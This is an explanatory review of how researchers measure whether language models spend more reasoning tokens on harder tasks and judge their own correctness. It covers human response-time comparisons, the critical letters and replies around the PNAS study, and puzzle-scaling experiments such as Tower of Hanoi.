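# Self-monitoring and effort scaling in language models: how they are measured and what the measurements show

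## What effort, difficulty and self-monitoring mean for a language model

A large language model is a computer program trained on a large amount of writing to continue text. People use it to answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out long jobs with little supervision. How much they can rely on the results depends partly on the model's self-monitoring and effort scaling. Self-monitoring is the ability to judge whether its own answer is, or will be, correct. Effort scaling is the degree to which it does more work on harder tasks.

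Effort scaling and self-monitoring matter together because if a model works longer on hard tasks but cannot detect whether the extra work succeeded, its failures look like its successes. If it can detect failure but never responds by working longer, retrying or asking for help, the user has to handle the failure instead.

Psychologists studied both abilities in people long before language models existed. The ideas need some translation before anyone can measure them in a machine.

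### Tokens and effort

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. To write, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text. Each run takes roughly the same amount of computation for a given model, so writing 2,000 tokens takes about ten times as much as writing 200.

Most of today's models are reasoning models, meaning that developers have trained them to write out working before they answer. Researchers call this working the reasoning trace and measure its length in reasoning tokens. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka warns against taking the word "reasoning" literally, because here it only means that the program writes an intermediate text that goes through the task step by step. The trace is still useful because the model reads it while writing, so it can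 use a sum it worked out earlier. The Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded its R1 model for correct final answers and a set format, without grading the content of the trace, and R1 still learned to go back and fix mistakes. It also wrote at length about very simple questions. Using more effort than a task needs is called overthinking, and using too little to solve it is called underthinking.

Newer models come with an effort setting, such as low, medium or high, with which the user tells the model how much to reason. Raschka describes how developers can build one. They put the effort label into the prompt during training and charge the model for each token it writes, with a higher price when the label is "low". For Inkling, a model from the company Thinking Machines Lab, the reward probably looks something like

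reward = correctness − λ(e) × number of tokens

where e is the effort the prompt asks for and λ(e) is the price per token, although the company hasn't published the exact formula. In principle a price like this should produce effort scaling by itself, since tokens only pay for themselves where they raise the chance of a correct answer. Whether it does in practice is something to measure.

Effort settings with the same name can produce very different amounts of reasoning in different models. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) ran current models on 544 questions that people find easy. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 14 reasoning tokens per question at low effort and 204 at its highest setting; Gemini 4 Neon averaged 787 at low and 9,852 at its highest. Providers split text into tokens differently, so the counts are only roughly comparable across companies, but this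 is unlikely to explain why Gemini's low setting used almost four times as many tokens as Astra's highest. Among slightly older models, *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) reports that average reasoning tokens never fell as the setting went up, while the peak varied about sevenfold between models. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) points out that identically named settings rely on different mechanisms, which may partly explain these differences.

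Effort scaling concerns how trace length changes across tasks when the user leaves the effort setting alone. If traces get longer when the user turns the setting from low to high, that shows the setting works, but it isn't evidence of effort scaling.

Researchers count tokens mostly because token counts track computation and are easy to get. Many providers hide the reasoning trace but still bill for its tokens, so researchers can still get the count. It serves roughly the same purpose as response time in experiments on people, and it is about as crude, since padding counts the same as tokens that make progress on the problem.

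### Monitoring and control

*Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) describes how people judge their own memories, for example when a student prepares for an exam. It divides the student's thinking into two levels. The object-level does the task, which here is learning and recalling the material. The meta-level keeps an updated model of how the task is going. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object-level to the meta-level, and control is the flow back, which can start, continue or stop an activity.

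Control gives no information about the system being controlled, so it is not much use without monitoring. Monitoring can exist without control, however. Nelson and Narens described a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no power over it. A language model would be doing the equivalent if it gave a wrong answer, wrote "30% confident" underneath and stopped. Working longer, trying again, withdrawing the answer or asking for help would be control.

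People study items longer when they expect them to be harder, although the correlation is far from perfect. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, people were told to keep studying each item until they were sure they would get everything right, and they then recalled 49%. They may have misjudged what they had learned, or they may have judged it well and stopped anyway. Study time alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, and neither can a language model's token count alone.

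A language model has no obvious pair of levels inside it; the same network writes the answer and the confidence rating. But Nelson and Narens's approach still carries over rather well. They treated a person as an imperfect measuring instrument and compared people's reports about themselves with test results to find the distortions. Researchers can likewise check whether the answers a model rates at 90% are right more often than the ones it rates at 50%, without deciding whether the model feels confident. In their survey of the field, *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) distinguish two properties of such ratings: calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of correct answers, and sensitivity, how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

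The timing of a judgment matters too:

- Before an attempt, a person or a model has only the question to go on. A student guesses which items will be hard to learn; a model can predict whether it will solve a problem, or how many tokens that will take. Only a judgment at this stage can set the initial plan.
- During an attempt there is some progress to look at, and the decision is whether to carry on, switch approach or stop.
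- After an attempt there is a finished answer to rate. The judgment comes too late to save effort already spent, but it can still trigger a second try or a request for help.

In people, judgments made at different stages of learning do not correlate highly, so Nelson and Narens suspected that these judgments draw on somewhat different aspects of memory. A model that accurately judges its finished answers may likewise be poor at predicting which questions it will get right, so the two abilities should be tested separately.

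Psychologists call all of this metacognition. The word has become popular in AI research, but Liu and colleagues found no consensus on its definition, and found that many papers use it for any procedure in which a model reviews and revises its output. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework from March 2026, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list ten abilities for comparing AI systems with people. One is metacognition, which they divide into self-knowledge, monitoring and control. They propose giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then calculating the share of people each system outperforms. According to the framework, good tests of metacognition were largely missing at the time. In the accompanying announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) invited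 outside researchers to write some and offered prize money.

### Hard for whom?

"Works more on harder tasks" sounds clear until someone has to say which tasks are harder. Researchers use three different yardsticks.

A task can be hard for people, which shows in how long they take or how often they get it wrong.

A task can be hard by construction, meaning that the experimenter makes it harder by adding steps, pieces or digits, without testing anyone. This assumes that every added step makes the task harder. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) made eight comparisons between easier and harder arithmetic. People were slower on the harder version in all eight, but the difference was statistically significant in only six. Carrying a digit reliably slowed them when the sum was in numerals, but not when it was in words.

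A task can also be hard for this model, meaning that the model often fails it over repeated tries. This measure is the closest to what a user cares about, but failure depends partly on effort. On the same 544 questions from Kelly and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 failed 20.7% of single tries at low effort and 8.3% at its maximum. If a model gets a question wrong because it puts in too little effort, the question counts as hard. A researcher may then conclude that the model gives hard questions little effort, when the low effort is why they were counted as hard.

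One way to soften this is to pool many models. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, took the records of thousands of models and fitted a formula from educational testing,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

in which θ is the ability of a model and β the difficulty of a question. When the two are equal, the model has an even chance. The fit finds all the abilities and difficulties at once from the table of who got what right. What comes out is difficulty for models in general, of course, and any single model may have its own weak spots.

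Measures of difficulty can disagree widely, as a question from *Humanity's First Exam* shows. It asks the model to list the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign in a picture. This is easy for people. All four who tried a similar question about second letters got it right, and questions about pictures typically took people about a minute. Judged by its construction, the question is moderately difficult, because the model must find a letter and name its colour for each of five words. Several models from different companies get it wrong, but it is not hard for every model, since GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of single tries right across the whole collection.

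This pattern extends beyond a single question. When Kelly and colleagues sorted their questions into 19 kinds, the kinds that people found easier tended to be harder for models, with a rank correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always solve, while counting objects in a picture was among the easiest kinds for people and among the hardest for models. However, the researchers had looked for questions that models get wrong, so the correlation describes an unusual set of questions rather than everyday use. By contrast, *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, found that models generally did better on puzzles that more people had solved. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgments had missed.

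The number of steps in a solution does not reliably measure difficulty either. Kordi and colleagues found that it correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 in GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and at −0.08 in MATH, a set of competition problems. The MATH result is probably weaker evidence against counting steps than it looks, because they used only the hardest level of MATH, and a narrow range of difficulty tends to shrink any correlation.

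A model might write very little about a deduction puzzle that takes people several minutes. If the model nearly always solves such puzzles, writing little is efficient, even though it looks like a failure to scale effort when difficulty is judged by how hard people find the puzzle.

### Correlation and slope

With tokens on one side and a yardstick of difficulty on the other, there are two basic ways to put a number on effort scaling. A correlation, written r, measures how consistently tokens rise with difficulty, on a scale from −1 to 1. A slope measures how much they rise. To get it, researchers fit a straight line,

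log₂(tokens) = a + b × difficulty

and report b. With logarithms to base 2, a slope of 1 means that tokens double with each level of difficulty, and a slope of 0 means that they don't change. Logarithms also take care of wordiness: a model that writes three times as much as another about everything gets the same slope.

The two numbers can tell very different stories. Here are two invented models on five tasks.

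| Difficulty | Model A, tokens | Model B, tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 2 | 1,010 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 1,020 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 1,030 | 8,000 |
| 5 | 1,040 | 4,000 |
| **Correlation (r)** | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| **Slope (b)** | 0.014 | 0.80 |

Model A's token use correlates almost perfectly with difficulty but hardly changes. Each level gets about 1% more tokens than the one before, and the hardest task gets 4% more than the easiest. Model B uses fewer tokens on level 3 than on level 2, but on average it adds about 74% per level. Model A is very likely overthinking the easy tasks, underthinking the hard ones, or both, yet it would rank above Model B on correlation alone.

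The correlation equals the slope multiplied by the standard deviation of the difficulties and divided by the standard deviation of the log token counts. Model A's counts barely vary, so dividing by their small standard deviation turns a tiny slope into a correlation of 1.

Slopes, however, depend on the units of difficulty. Studies define a difficulty "level" differently, so their slopes are rarely comparable, whereas correlations at least share a scale. The problem eases when difficulty is measured by human response time, with both response time and token count in logarithms. A slope of 1 then means that the model uses twice as many tokens on a task that takes people twice as long.

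Published work uses both. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) correlated log reasoning tokens with log human response times over 50 items, and found a positive relation for OpenAI's o4-mini and no significant one for DeepSeek-R1. In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) fitted a line to log tokens for 820 problems and found that token use grew roughly exponentially with difficulty. However, they averaged the counts over all their models and settings, so the line can't show how steeply any one model's token use rises with difficulty. Their difficulty estimates also come from the models' own scores, which raises the problem already described.

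Accuracy is no substitute for either number. A model that spends exactly 1,000 tokens on every task could still fall from 95% accuracy on easy tasks to 20% on hard ones. A model that doubles its tokens at each level of difficulty could show the same drop, if the tasks get harder faster than the extra tokens can make up for.

Real models can use more tokens on harder problems and still do worse. On the logic puzzles in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek V3.2 solved 51.4% at the "Human normal" level, but its accuracy collapsed at "Human hard", even though it wrote more tokens there. Effort can also change a great deal while accuracy barely changes. Kelly and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Neon got 96.9% of single tries right at low effort and 96.8% at its highest setting, where it used more than twelve times as many tokens.

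## Reasoning length compared with human response times

The best-known evidence of effort scaling uses human response time to measure difficulty. It comes from *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, which Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues published in PNAS in November 2025. They gave the same problems to volunteers and to DeepSeek-R1, timed the volunteers and counted R1's reasoning tokens. According to the MIT News article *The cost of thinking*, de Varda didn't time the model because its speed depends more on the hardware than on the work a problem takes.

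The problems came from seven tasks. Two were arithmetic, one written in numerals and one in words. The others were syllogisms, judgments about whether statements are logically consistent, relational reasoning (if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, who is tallest?), intuitive judgments about short stories, and ARC puzzles. In an ARC puzzle, the solver works out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another and applies it to a new grid.

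The researchers tested whether R1 writes more about problems that take people longer, both within a task (comparing one syllogism with another, for example) and across tasks (comparing one kind of problem with another). *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Yueqing Hu and Tianhong Wang), which later reused most of the tasks, reports the results as an average correlation of 0.57 within tasks and a correlation of 0.97 across them. *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) reports that the seven within-task correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.89 and that other models with downloadable weights behaved much the same way.

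A correlation of 0.57 means that trace length accounts for about a third of the variation in human response times. That is a large share for two such different systems, especially since nobody trained R1 to match people's timing.

### Why the cross-task figure is weaker than it looks

The 0.97 correlation is more striking, but it is based on only seven points, one for each task. If the seven were a random sample of reasoning tasks, the usual 95% interval would run from about 0.80 to just under 1, so chance alone would be an unlikely explanation. But they are not a random sample. MIT News reports that arithmetic took people the least time and models the least reasoning, while ARC puzzles took both the most. A couple of points at each extreme can raise a correlation substantially, regardless of the points in between. Many other measures are also low for arithmetic and high for ARC's coloured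 grids, and even the number of symbols on the screen would probably correlate well with human response times.

Hu and Wang left out the ARC puzzles and tested different models. Their cross-task correlation was about 0.89 on six points, and the same calculation gives an interval from roughly 0.30 to 0.99. Because the models changed along with the tasks, the drop may not be due to leaving out ARC. Six or seven tasks are also too few to estimate the correlation precisely.

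Averaging also raises the cross-task correlation. Each point is the mean of many problems and many people, which cancels out most of the scatter. The effect can be large. In Davidson's experiment, 1,854 people and six reasoning models chose which of two invented social media posts more clearly broke a hate speech policy. For single decisions, trace length and human time correlated at only 0.15 to 0.19. Davidson then grouped the decisions by the kinds of offensive language in the two posts, which gave 28 combinations with close to a thousand decisions in each. The averages for these groups correlated at 0.85 to 0.93.

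Both sets of numbers are right. The high numbers show that models write more about the kinds of case that take people longer. The low numbers show that the length of a single trace accounts for 2 to 4% of the variation in how long one person takes over that case. Some of the unexplained variation comes from the people, who read at different speeds and get distracted. But the low numbers are the relevant ones for anyone who hopes to identify individual difficult cases by their long traces.

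The within-task correlations from the original experiment are the better evidence of effort scaling. They are an intermediate case, averaged over people but not over problems, and each is based on at least 20 problems in the versions that Hu and Wang used.

### Three letters and three replies

PNAS printed three critical letters in 2026, each with a reply from de Varda and colleagues.

Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues argue in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* (2026) that R1 and similar models have simply learned how long an answer to a hard-looking problem should be, because they were trained on worked solutions that are longer for harder problems. As evidence, they report that accuracy barely changed in five of six tasks when they varied how much OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B reasoned, including when they removed the reasoning trace altogether.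 They also found that people took longer over sums with double-digit numbers than single-digit ones, while the model used a similar number of tokens for both.

The first finding is less damaging than it sounds. If a model already gets every sum right, more tokens can't improve its accuracy. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Han-yu Wang, 2026) dropped arithmetic from a reanalysis of the original data because all the reasoning models were at ceiling. A model can also overthink every problem and still write more about the harder ones. The comparison of sums is a more direct challenge, although it used only 12 problems.

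De Varda and colleagues replied that traces are linked to accuracy and that their length captures some of the main things that make a problem complex. Other work gives two further reasons to doubt that the models merely copy the length of worked solutions. First, Davidson points out that developers also train models such as R1 by rewarding correct answers, with no worked solution to copy, and that this too can shape how much the models write. Second, in an experiment summarised by Hu and Wang, Hu and other colleagues looked at models trained only to imitate a reasoning model's traces. Trace length correlated with human response times at 0.64 on average for the original models and 0.34 for the imitators. If copying long solutions were enough to produce the match, the imitators' correlation should have been much higher.

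A learned habit also isn't obviously a problem for effort scaling, since a model that has learned to write more when a problem looks hard does scale its effort. The habit would fail on a hard problem that looks easy, because the model would use too few tokens. Davidson's posts partly test this, because they were all about the same length and had no correct answers to train on. When both posts contained the same slur, so that nobody could decide by picking the more offensive word, people took 31% longer and every model wrote more, from 51% more for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 306% more for Qwen 3.5 9B. Davidson concedes that models may have learned a general tendency to write at length about close comparisons. That tendency would still be useful to someone who wants to know which decisions are close.

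Hu's letter raises a different worry, that a trace could be "performative scaffolding", meaning text that influences what the model writes next without representing the computation that produces the answer. If so, its length may be a poor measure of how much work the answer needed. *Performative Thinking?* (2025), which Hu and Wang cite on this point, examined the link between trace length and difficulty in models trained from scratch, and its subtitle calls the correlation "brittle".

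There is also some direct evidence of padding. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* used probes, which are small programs trained to predict a model's eventual answer from its internal activity while it is still writing. Models often kept reasoning after the probe could tell what they would answer, and stopping them early saved up to 68% of the tokens with little loss of accuracy. How often models padded their reasoning depended on the difficulty of the task. Token counts therefore understate how steeply the useful work rises with difficulty if models pad easy problems more, and overstate it if they pad hard ones more.

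De Varda and colleagues replied that the length of a trace can track the effort of human thinking even if the trace isn't faithful. People's spoken accounts of how they solve a problem don't fully reveal their thinking either, and psychologists still use them. De Varda had already told MIT News that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and that the real computation probably doesn't happen in language. The reply seems fair as far as effort is concerned, since generating a token takes as much computation whether or not it reflects the model's actual reasoning. But length doesn't measure how much of that computation was necessary, so Hu's worry still applies.

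The third letter, by Marin Dujmović, argues that two systems can have matching profiles of behaviour without sharing a mechanism. It gives the example of a bird and a car, which both take longer to travel further but move by different mechanisms. De Varda and colleagues replied that the match is an empirical phenomenon worth explaining, and that they place it at the "rational" level, where the two systems may spread their effort similarly because the problems require it, whatever their internal workings. The two sides therefore hardly disagree about mechanisms. Someone who only wants to know whether a model works more on harder problems doesn't need the mechanisms to match.

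### Changing the effort setting

Hu and Wang noticed that all six contributions examined whether the match between models and people exists, but none examined whether it changes with the amount of reasoning. The match might get stronger as a model reasons more, or it might peak at medium effort, with underthinking below and overthinking above. It might also not change at all, which would suggest that training fixes how a model divides its effort among problems.

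Hu and Wang ran GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B on six of the original tasks at low, medium and high effort. For each model, task and effort setting, they correlated the logarithm of the token count with the logarithm of human response time. The correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 depending on the task, but hardly changed with effort within a task. The mean correlation was about 0.52 at low effort and 0.51 at medium and high, after converting back from the scale they used for averaging.

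They also addressed the dispute about arithmetic, using four contrasts from the reply to Vankov and colleagues: addition against subtraction, no carrying against carrying, two numbers against three, and one digit against two. They tested each contrast with problems in numerals and in words, on two models at three effort settings, for a total of 48 comparisons. In 47 of them, the model wrote more for the version that is harder for people. The exception was GPT-OSS-20B at high effort on one-digit against two-digit problems in words, where the difference was practically zero. The larger model's token counts rose significantly with carrying when the problems were in numerals, which is also where carrying reliably slows people down.

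This may be compatible with the findings of Vankov and colleagues, even though they saw no such rise between one-digit and two-digit sums. Hu and Wang counted how often the difference went in the right direction, so a difference of a few tokens counts as much as a doubling. Vankov and colleagues were struck by how small the difference was compared with the one in people. Token counts could rise nearly every time but only slightly, as Model A's did in the earlier table. A slope would help settle this, but neither group reports one.

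Hu and Wang acknowledge that on arithmetic, average trace length was practically the same at low and high effort. It changed more on the logic and relational tasks, but the change was still small compared with the differences between tasks. If the traces hardly change, their correlation with human times can't change much either, so the 48 arithmetic comparisons are closer to 16 comparisons, each made three times.

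The second weakness is the limited statistical evidence that the settings don't differ. Hu and Wang calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real difference between two settings with how well they fit no difference. The factors were 0.41, 0.43 and 0.42, so the data fit no difference about 2.4 times better. By convention, a factor must be below one third to count as even moderate evidence for no difference, and each test had only 12 pairs of correlations.

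Hu and Wang conclude that the effort setting limits the number of tokens a model can use rather than scaling how many it uses, and that models acquire their human-like allocation during training. They add that the match is unlikely to be a coincidence, because a coincidence would not be expected to survive an intervention. But this intervention was too weak to disrupt much. The result is also limited to two models from one family, on tasks that needed little reasoning. A much better test would use a model that responds strongly to the setting, such as Gemini 4 Neon.

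### Other tasks and other confounds

Two of the 2026 follow-ups moved the comparison to tasks that the original experiment didn't include.

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) reports a clearer positive result. Abductive reasoning means finding the best explanation. In one of the study's 160 items, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The reader chooses whether this is better explained by Alec jumping up in front of everyone or by Alec's phone ringing during a performance. Arthur picked this kind of problem because its form doesn't reveal its difficulty. With syllogisms, a model might write more just because it recognises a difficult type.

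Arthur also controlled for item length, since longer items take people longer to read and a model may write more about them simply because there is more text. Item length alone correlated with human response time at 0.67. With length controlled for, token counts still correlated positively with response time for all seven reasoning models, from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-120B, with R1 at 0.33. Hu and Wang did not control for length, so some of their within-task correlations may partly reflect the length of the problems.

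DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, reached 0.20 when Arthur asked it to think step by step. The gap between R1 and V3 was not statistically significant (p = 0.22), so it is harder to attribute the match to reasoning training, although 160 items could easily be too few to detect a real difference of this size.

Token counts from single runs are also noisy. Arthur ran GPT-OSS-20B on every item 25 times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and averaged the counts. This raised the correlation with human response times from 0.41 to 0.55. Qwen3-32B's correlation rose from 0.23 to 0.32, and R1's rose only slightly. Arthur suggests that the same noise may have lowered the within-task correlations in the original experiment.

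*Pseudowords as probes* reported results that were mixed at best. Italian speakers saw a real word such as *alcolismo* (alcoholism) and chose which of two made-up words, *enfi* or *mavinchi*, seemed closer in meaning. In a second experiment, they matched one made-up word to two real ones. The researchers ran R1 and o4-mini on both experiments with two different prompts, which gave eight correlations between tokens and response times. Only the positive correlation of 0.28 for o4-mini, mentioned earlier, was significant. With eight tests, there would be roughly a one in three chance of at least one significant result even if tokens and response times were unrelated.

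However, that isn't strong evidence against effort scaling. With 50 items per experiment, a true correlation of 0.3 would reach significance only a little more than half the time. In the second experiment, o4-mini also wrote more about items on which people's choices were evenly split, with both prompts. And in the first experiment, neither reasoning model agreed with people's choices reliably more often than chance. If the models aren't sensitive to whatever makes *mavinchi* sound right to an Italian, there is little reason to expect them to reason at greater length where Italians take longer to respond.

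Davidson's posts and the follow-ups together support a modest version of the original claim. Models tend to write more about problems that take people longer, but the correlations are usually well below 0.57 once researchers look at single problems and correct for length. Nobody has yet found a task where models clearly write less about the problems that take people longer.

### Failed attempts at the same problem

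The correlations so far all compare different problems. Han-yu Wang (a different Wang from Hu's co-author) compares attempts at the same problem that turn out differently. Wang calls the difference between problems "difficulty registration", meaning longer attempts on harder problems, and the difference between attempts at the same problem "deliberation allocation", meaning how further work is distributed once a problem has proved difficult.

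Suppose a model makes ten attempts at an easy problem and ten at a hard one.

| Problem | Right attempts | Wrong attempts | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9, at 1,000 tokens each | 1, at 2,000 tokens | 1,100 |
| Hard | 3, at 5,000 tokens each | 7, at 6,000 tokens each | 5,700 |
| Both together | 12, averaging 2,000 | 8, averaging 5,500 | 3,400 |

The model uses about five times as many tokens on the hard problem as on the easy one, which is effort scaling. Its wrong attempts are also 3,500 tokens longer than its right ones on average, but this gap overstates how much longer the model reasons when it fails. On either problem alone, a wrong attempt is only 1,000 tokens longer. The other 2,500 tokens arise because seven of the eight wrong attempts were at the hard problem, where every attempt is long.

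Now suppose a second model writes more when it succeeds. On the easy problem, it writes 1,200 tokens when right and 200 when wrong, and on the hard problem 6,400 when right and 5,400 when wrong. If it has the same numbers of right and wrong attempts as the first model, its averages are again 1,100 and 5,700. A study that compares only the averages for each problem can't distinguish it from the first model, which writes more when it fails.

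To separate the two effects, Wang fitted an equation of roughly this form to the data that de Varda and colleagues had released and to the human records behind them:

log(duration) = problem + solver + β × correct

Duration is measured in seconds for people and tokens for models. Each problem has its own baseline to adjust for difficulty, and each model has one to adjust for its general wordiness. The remaining difference in duration between successful and failed attempts at the same problem is β, which is positive if successful attempts are longer and negative if they are shorter. For the model in the table, β is about −0.34, meaning that its failed attempts are about 40% longer than its successful ones after adjusting for difficulty.

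On the ARC puzzles, people and models differed in this way. Trace length rose with human response time across puzzles, but only weakly, with rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.30. On the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed traces were about 26% longer than their successful ones. When Wang fitted people and models together, the two values of β differed by 0.66 (95% interval 0.50 to 0.81), which is nearly a factor of two in duration.

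Part of the human pattern seems to come from people giving up. Among failed attempts at ARC puzzles, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the grid and the slowest quarter had 79, so some people stopped early while others worked hard and still got it wrong. Controlling for the number of edits reduced the human β from 0.24 to about 0.13. The models' failed traces contained more hedging words, such as "wait" and "actually", than successful traces of similar length, except on the relational task, where they contained more repetition instead.

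The released model data include only one attempt per model per problem, so nobody could compare ten attempts by one model, as in the table. Wang's β for models comes from problems that some models solved and others didn't, and it measures whether the models that failed wrote more than was usual for them. This isn't quite the same comparison, because a puzzle might be unusually hard for one model, which would then both write more about it and fail. Successes were also scarce, because the models did poorly on ARC: QwQ-32B got 380 of 400 puzzles wrong and R1 got 237 of 298 wrong. The strongest models of late 2026 could behave differently.

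The pattern also holds less well on some tasks than on others. On the intuitive task, the estimates fit the pattern, but the human one is not statistically significant. On the relational task, β for the models was +0.31 when Wang fitted them alone and −0.50 when fitted together with people, and each model had made only five to eight mistakes. The first version of Wang's abstract, from June 2026, presented the opposite patterns in people and models as a general finding. The latest version limits them to the ARC puzzles and, more tentatively, the intuitive task.

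It is tempting to read long failed traces as wasted effort, but they might not be. Someone looking for lost keys stops on finding them, so the longest searches are often the ones that fail, and this doesn't make searching a bad idea. Wang puts this in terms of the value of one more step. A solver should continue as long as

expected improvement from the next step > cost of the next step

and that depends on what the solver can expect at the time, before anyone knows how the attempt will end. A model might run long because it still has promising things to try. It might also run long because its training rewarded features of long answers, in which case it would carry on after the extra tokens had stopped helping. Trace lengths alone fit both explanations.

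Wang proposes an experiment that could distinguish between two explanations for long reasoning traces that end in wrong answers. The experiment would run the same model on the same problem many times, randomly assign each run a token budget, and measure accuracy at each budget. If accuracy keeps rising with the budget, the long failures result from a policy that improves accuracy on average. If accuracy levels off while the traces keep growing, the model is generating more tokens without getting closer to a solution.

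## Puzzles made harder step by step

Researchers can vary the size of one kind of puzzle instead of timing people. They choose what to increase, such as the number of disks in a stack, and generate puzzles at each size. Then they record how often a model solves them and how many tokens it uses. The rules stay the same, and a program can check every answer. The puzzles can range from ones every model solves to ones no model solves, so researchers can see what happens to effort when a task becomes too hard.

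### Tents and towers

In the puzzle Tents, some cells of a grid contain trees, and the player places a tent next to each tree. No two tents may touch, even diagonally, and numbers along the edge give the number of tents in each row and column. Estermann and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity*, gave Tents puzzles to four reasoning models and measured puzzle size by the number of cells. An ordinary program can solve Tents in time proportional to the number of cells, so they expected the models' token counts to grow linearly too.

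On the puzzles that the models solved, token use grew roughly linearly with puzzle size for OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The slopes were similar, although R1 used more tokens at every size. No model solved a puzzle with more than 100 cells. o3-mini's token use peaked around that size and fell on larger grids. Estermann and Wattenhofer suggested that the fall might be a "frustration" effect, but they didn't see it in the other three models.

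They also found that o3-mini's line was steeper at higher effort settings. That would happen even if the setting only multiplied every token count by the same factor, so it doesn't show that the setting changes how the model divides its effort between small and large puzzles.

A few months later, researchers at Apple found the same rise and fall in more models. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles:

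| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n disks to another peg, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for n = 3, then roughly linear |
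| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks into a given stack | Roughly linear |

The models tested were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini at two effort settings, DeepSeek's R1, and a smaller model derived from R1. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens for Claude and the DeepSeek models. A simulator carried out each move in turn, and any illegal move failed the attempt.

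Every model's accuracy eventually fell to almost zero. Token use at first rose with puzzle size, but it started to fall near the point where accuracy collapsed, usually with much of the token budget unused. This drop in token use was steepest for o3-mini and mildest for Claude. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning has a fundamental scaling limit. The paper received wide press coverage and, within days, a rebuttal.

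### Could output limits explain the collapse?

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment drafted largely by the model Claude Opus, objected that a Tower of Hanoi solution soon gets too long to write down. Simple arithmetic can test this. To move n disks, the player moves the n − 1 smaller disks out of the way, moves the largest disk, and then moves the smaller ones back on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves,

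M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1

and since one disk takes one move, M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Lawsen estimates 10 tokens per move.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens to write the list once |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

A limit of 64,000 tokens fits the full solution for 12 disks but not for 13, so the objection is correct for the largest towers. Shojaee and colleagues removed everything above 12 disks from the revised paper. But the models' accuracy started to collapse at 7 or 8 disks, where the full solution would fit within the limit 25 times.

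Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit, but argues that the models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. In one replication, a model broke off its list "to avoid making this too long". Such misjudgment may well explain some of the short answers, but it doesn't explain illegal moves. With 8 disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255.

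Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the objection directly in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. Although no single answer was long, success still dropped at around 8 disks.

The collapse may be less dramatic than it looks, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves on which R1 can make a mistake. R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts with 8 disks and practically none with 9. If its chance of a mistake were the same on every move, a chance of about 0.7% would give 18.2% success over the 255 moves that 8 disks require. Over the 511 moves for 9 disks, the same chance would give about 3%, which is less than one success in 25 attempts. R1's results could therefore fall this sharply without any loss of ability between 8 disks and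 9.

A constant error rate isn't the whole explanation. If it were, the first mistake in a failed 8-disk attempt would come at around move 90 on average, about twice as late as it typically did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also sometimes made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with 10.

The idea fits simpler tasks better. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, gave five small and medium-sized models derived from R1 tasks such as adding up n numbers, with n as high as 500. Accuracy fell roughly as

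accuracy ≈ floor + (start − floor) × e^(−n/ν)

where ν measures how large a task the model can handle. An exponential fall is what a constant error rate predicts, with about one mistake per ν numbers. For addition, ν was about 26 in the smallest model and 364 in the largest. Among correct answers, token use grew as a power of n, and the larger models were hardly more economical than the smaller ones.

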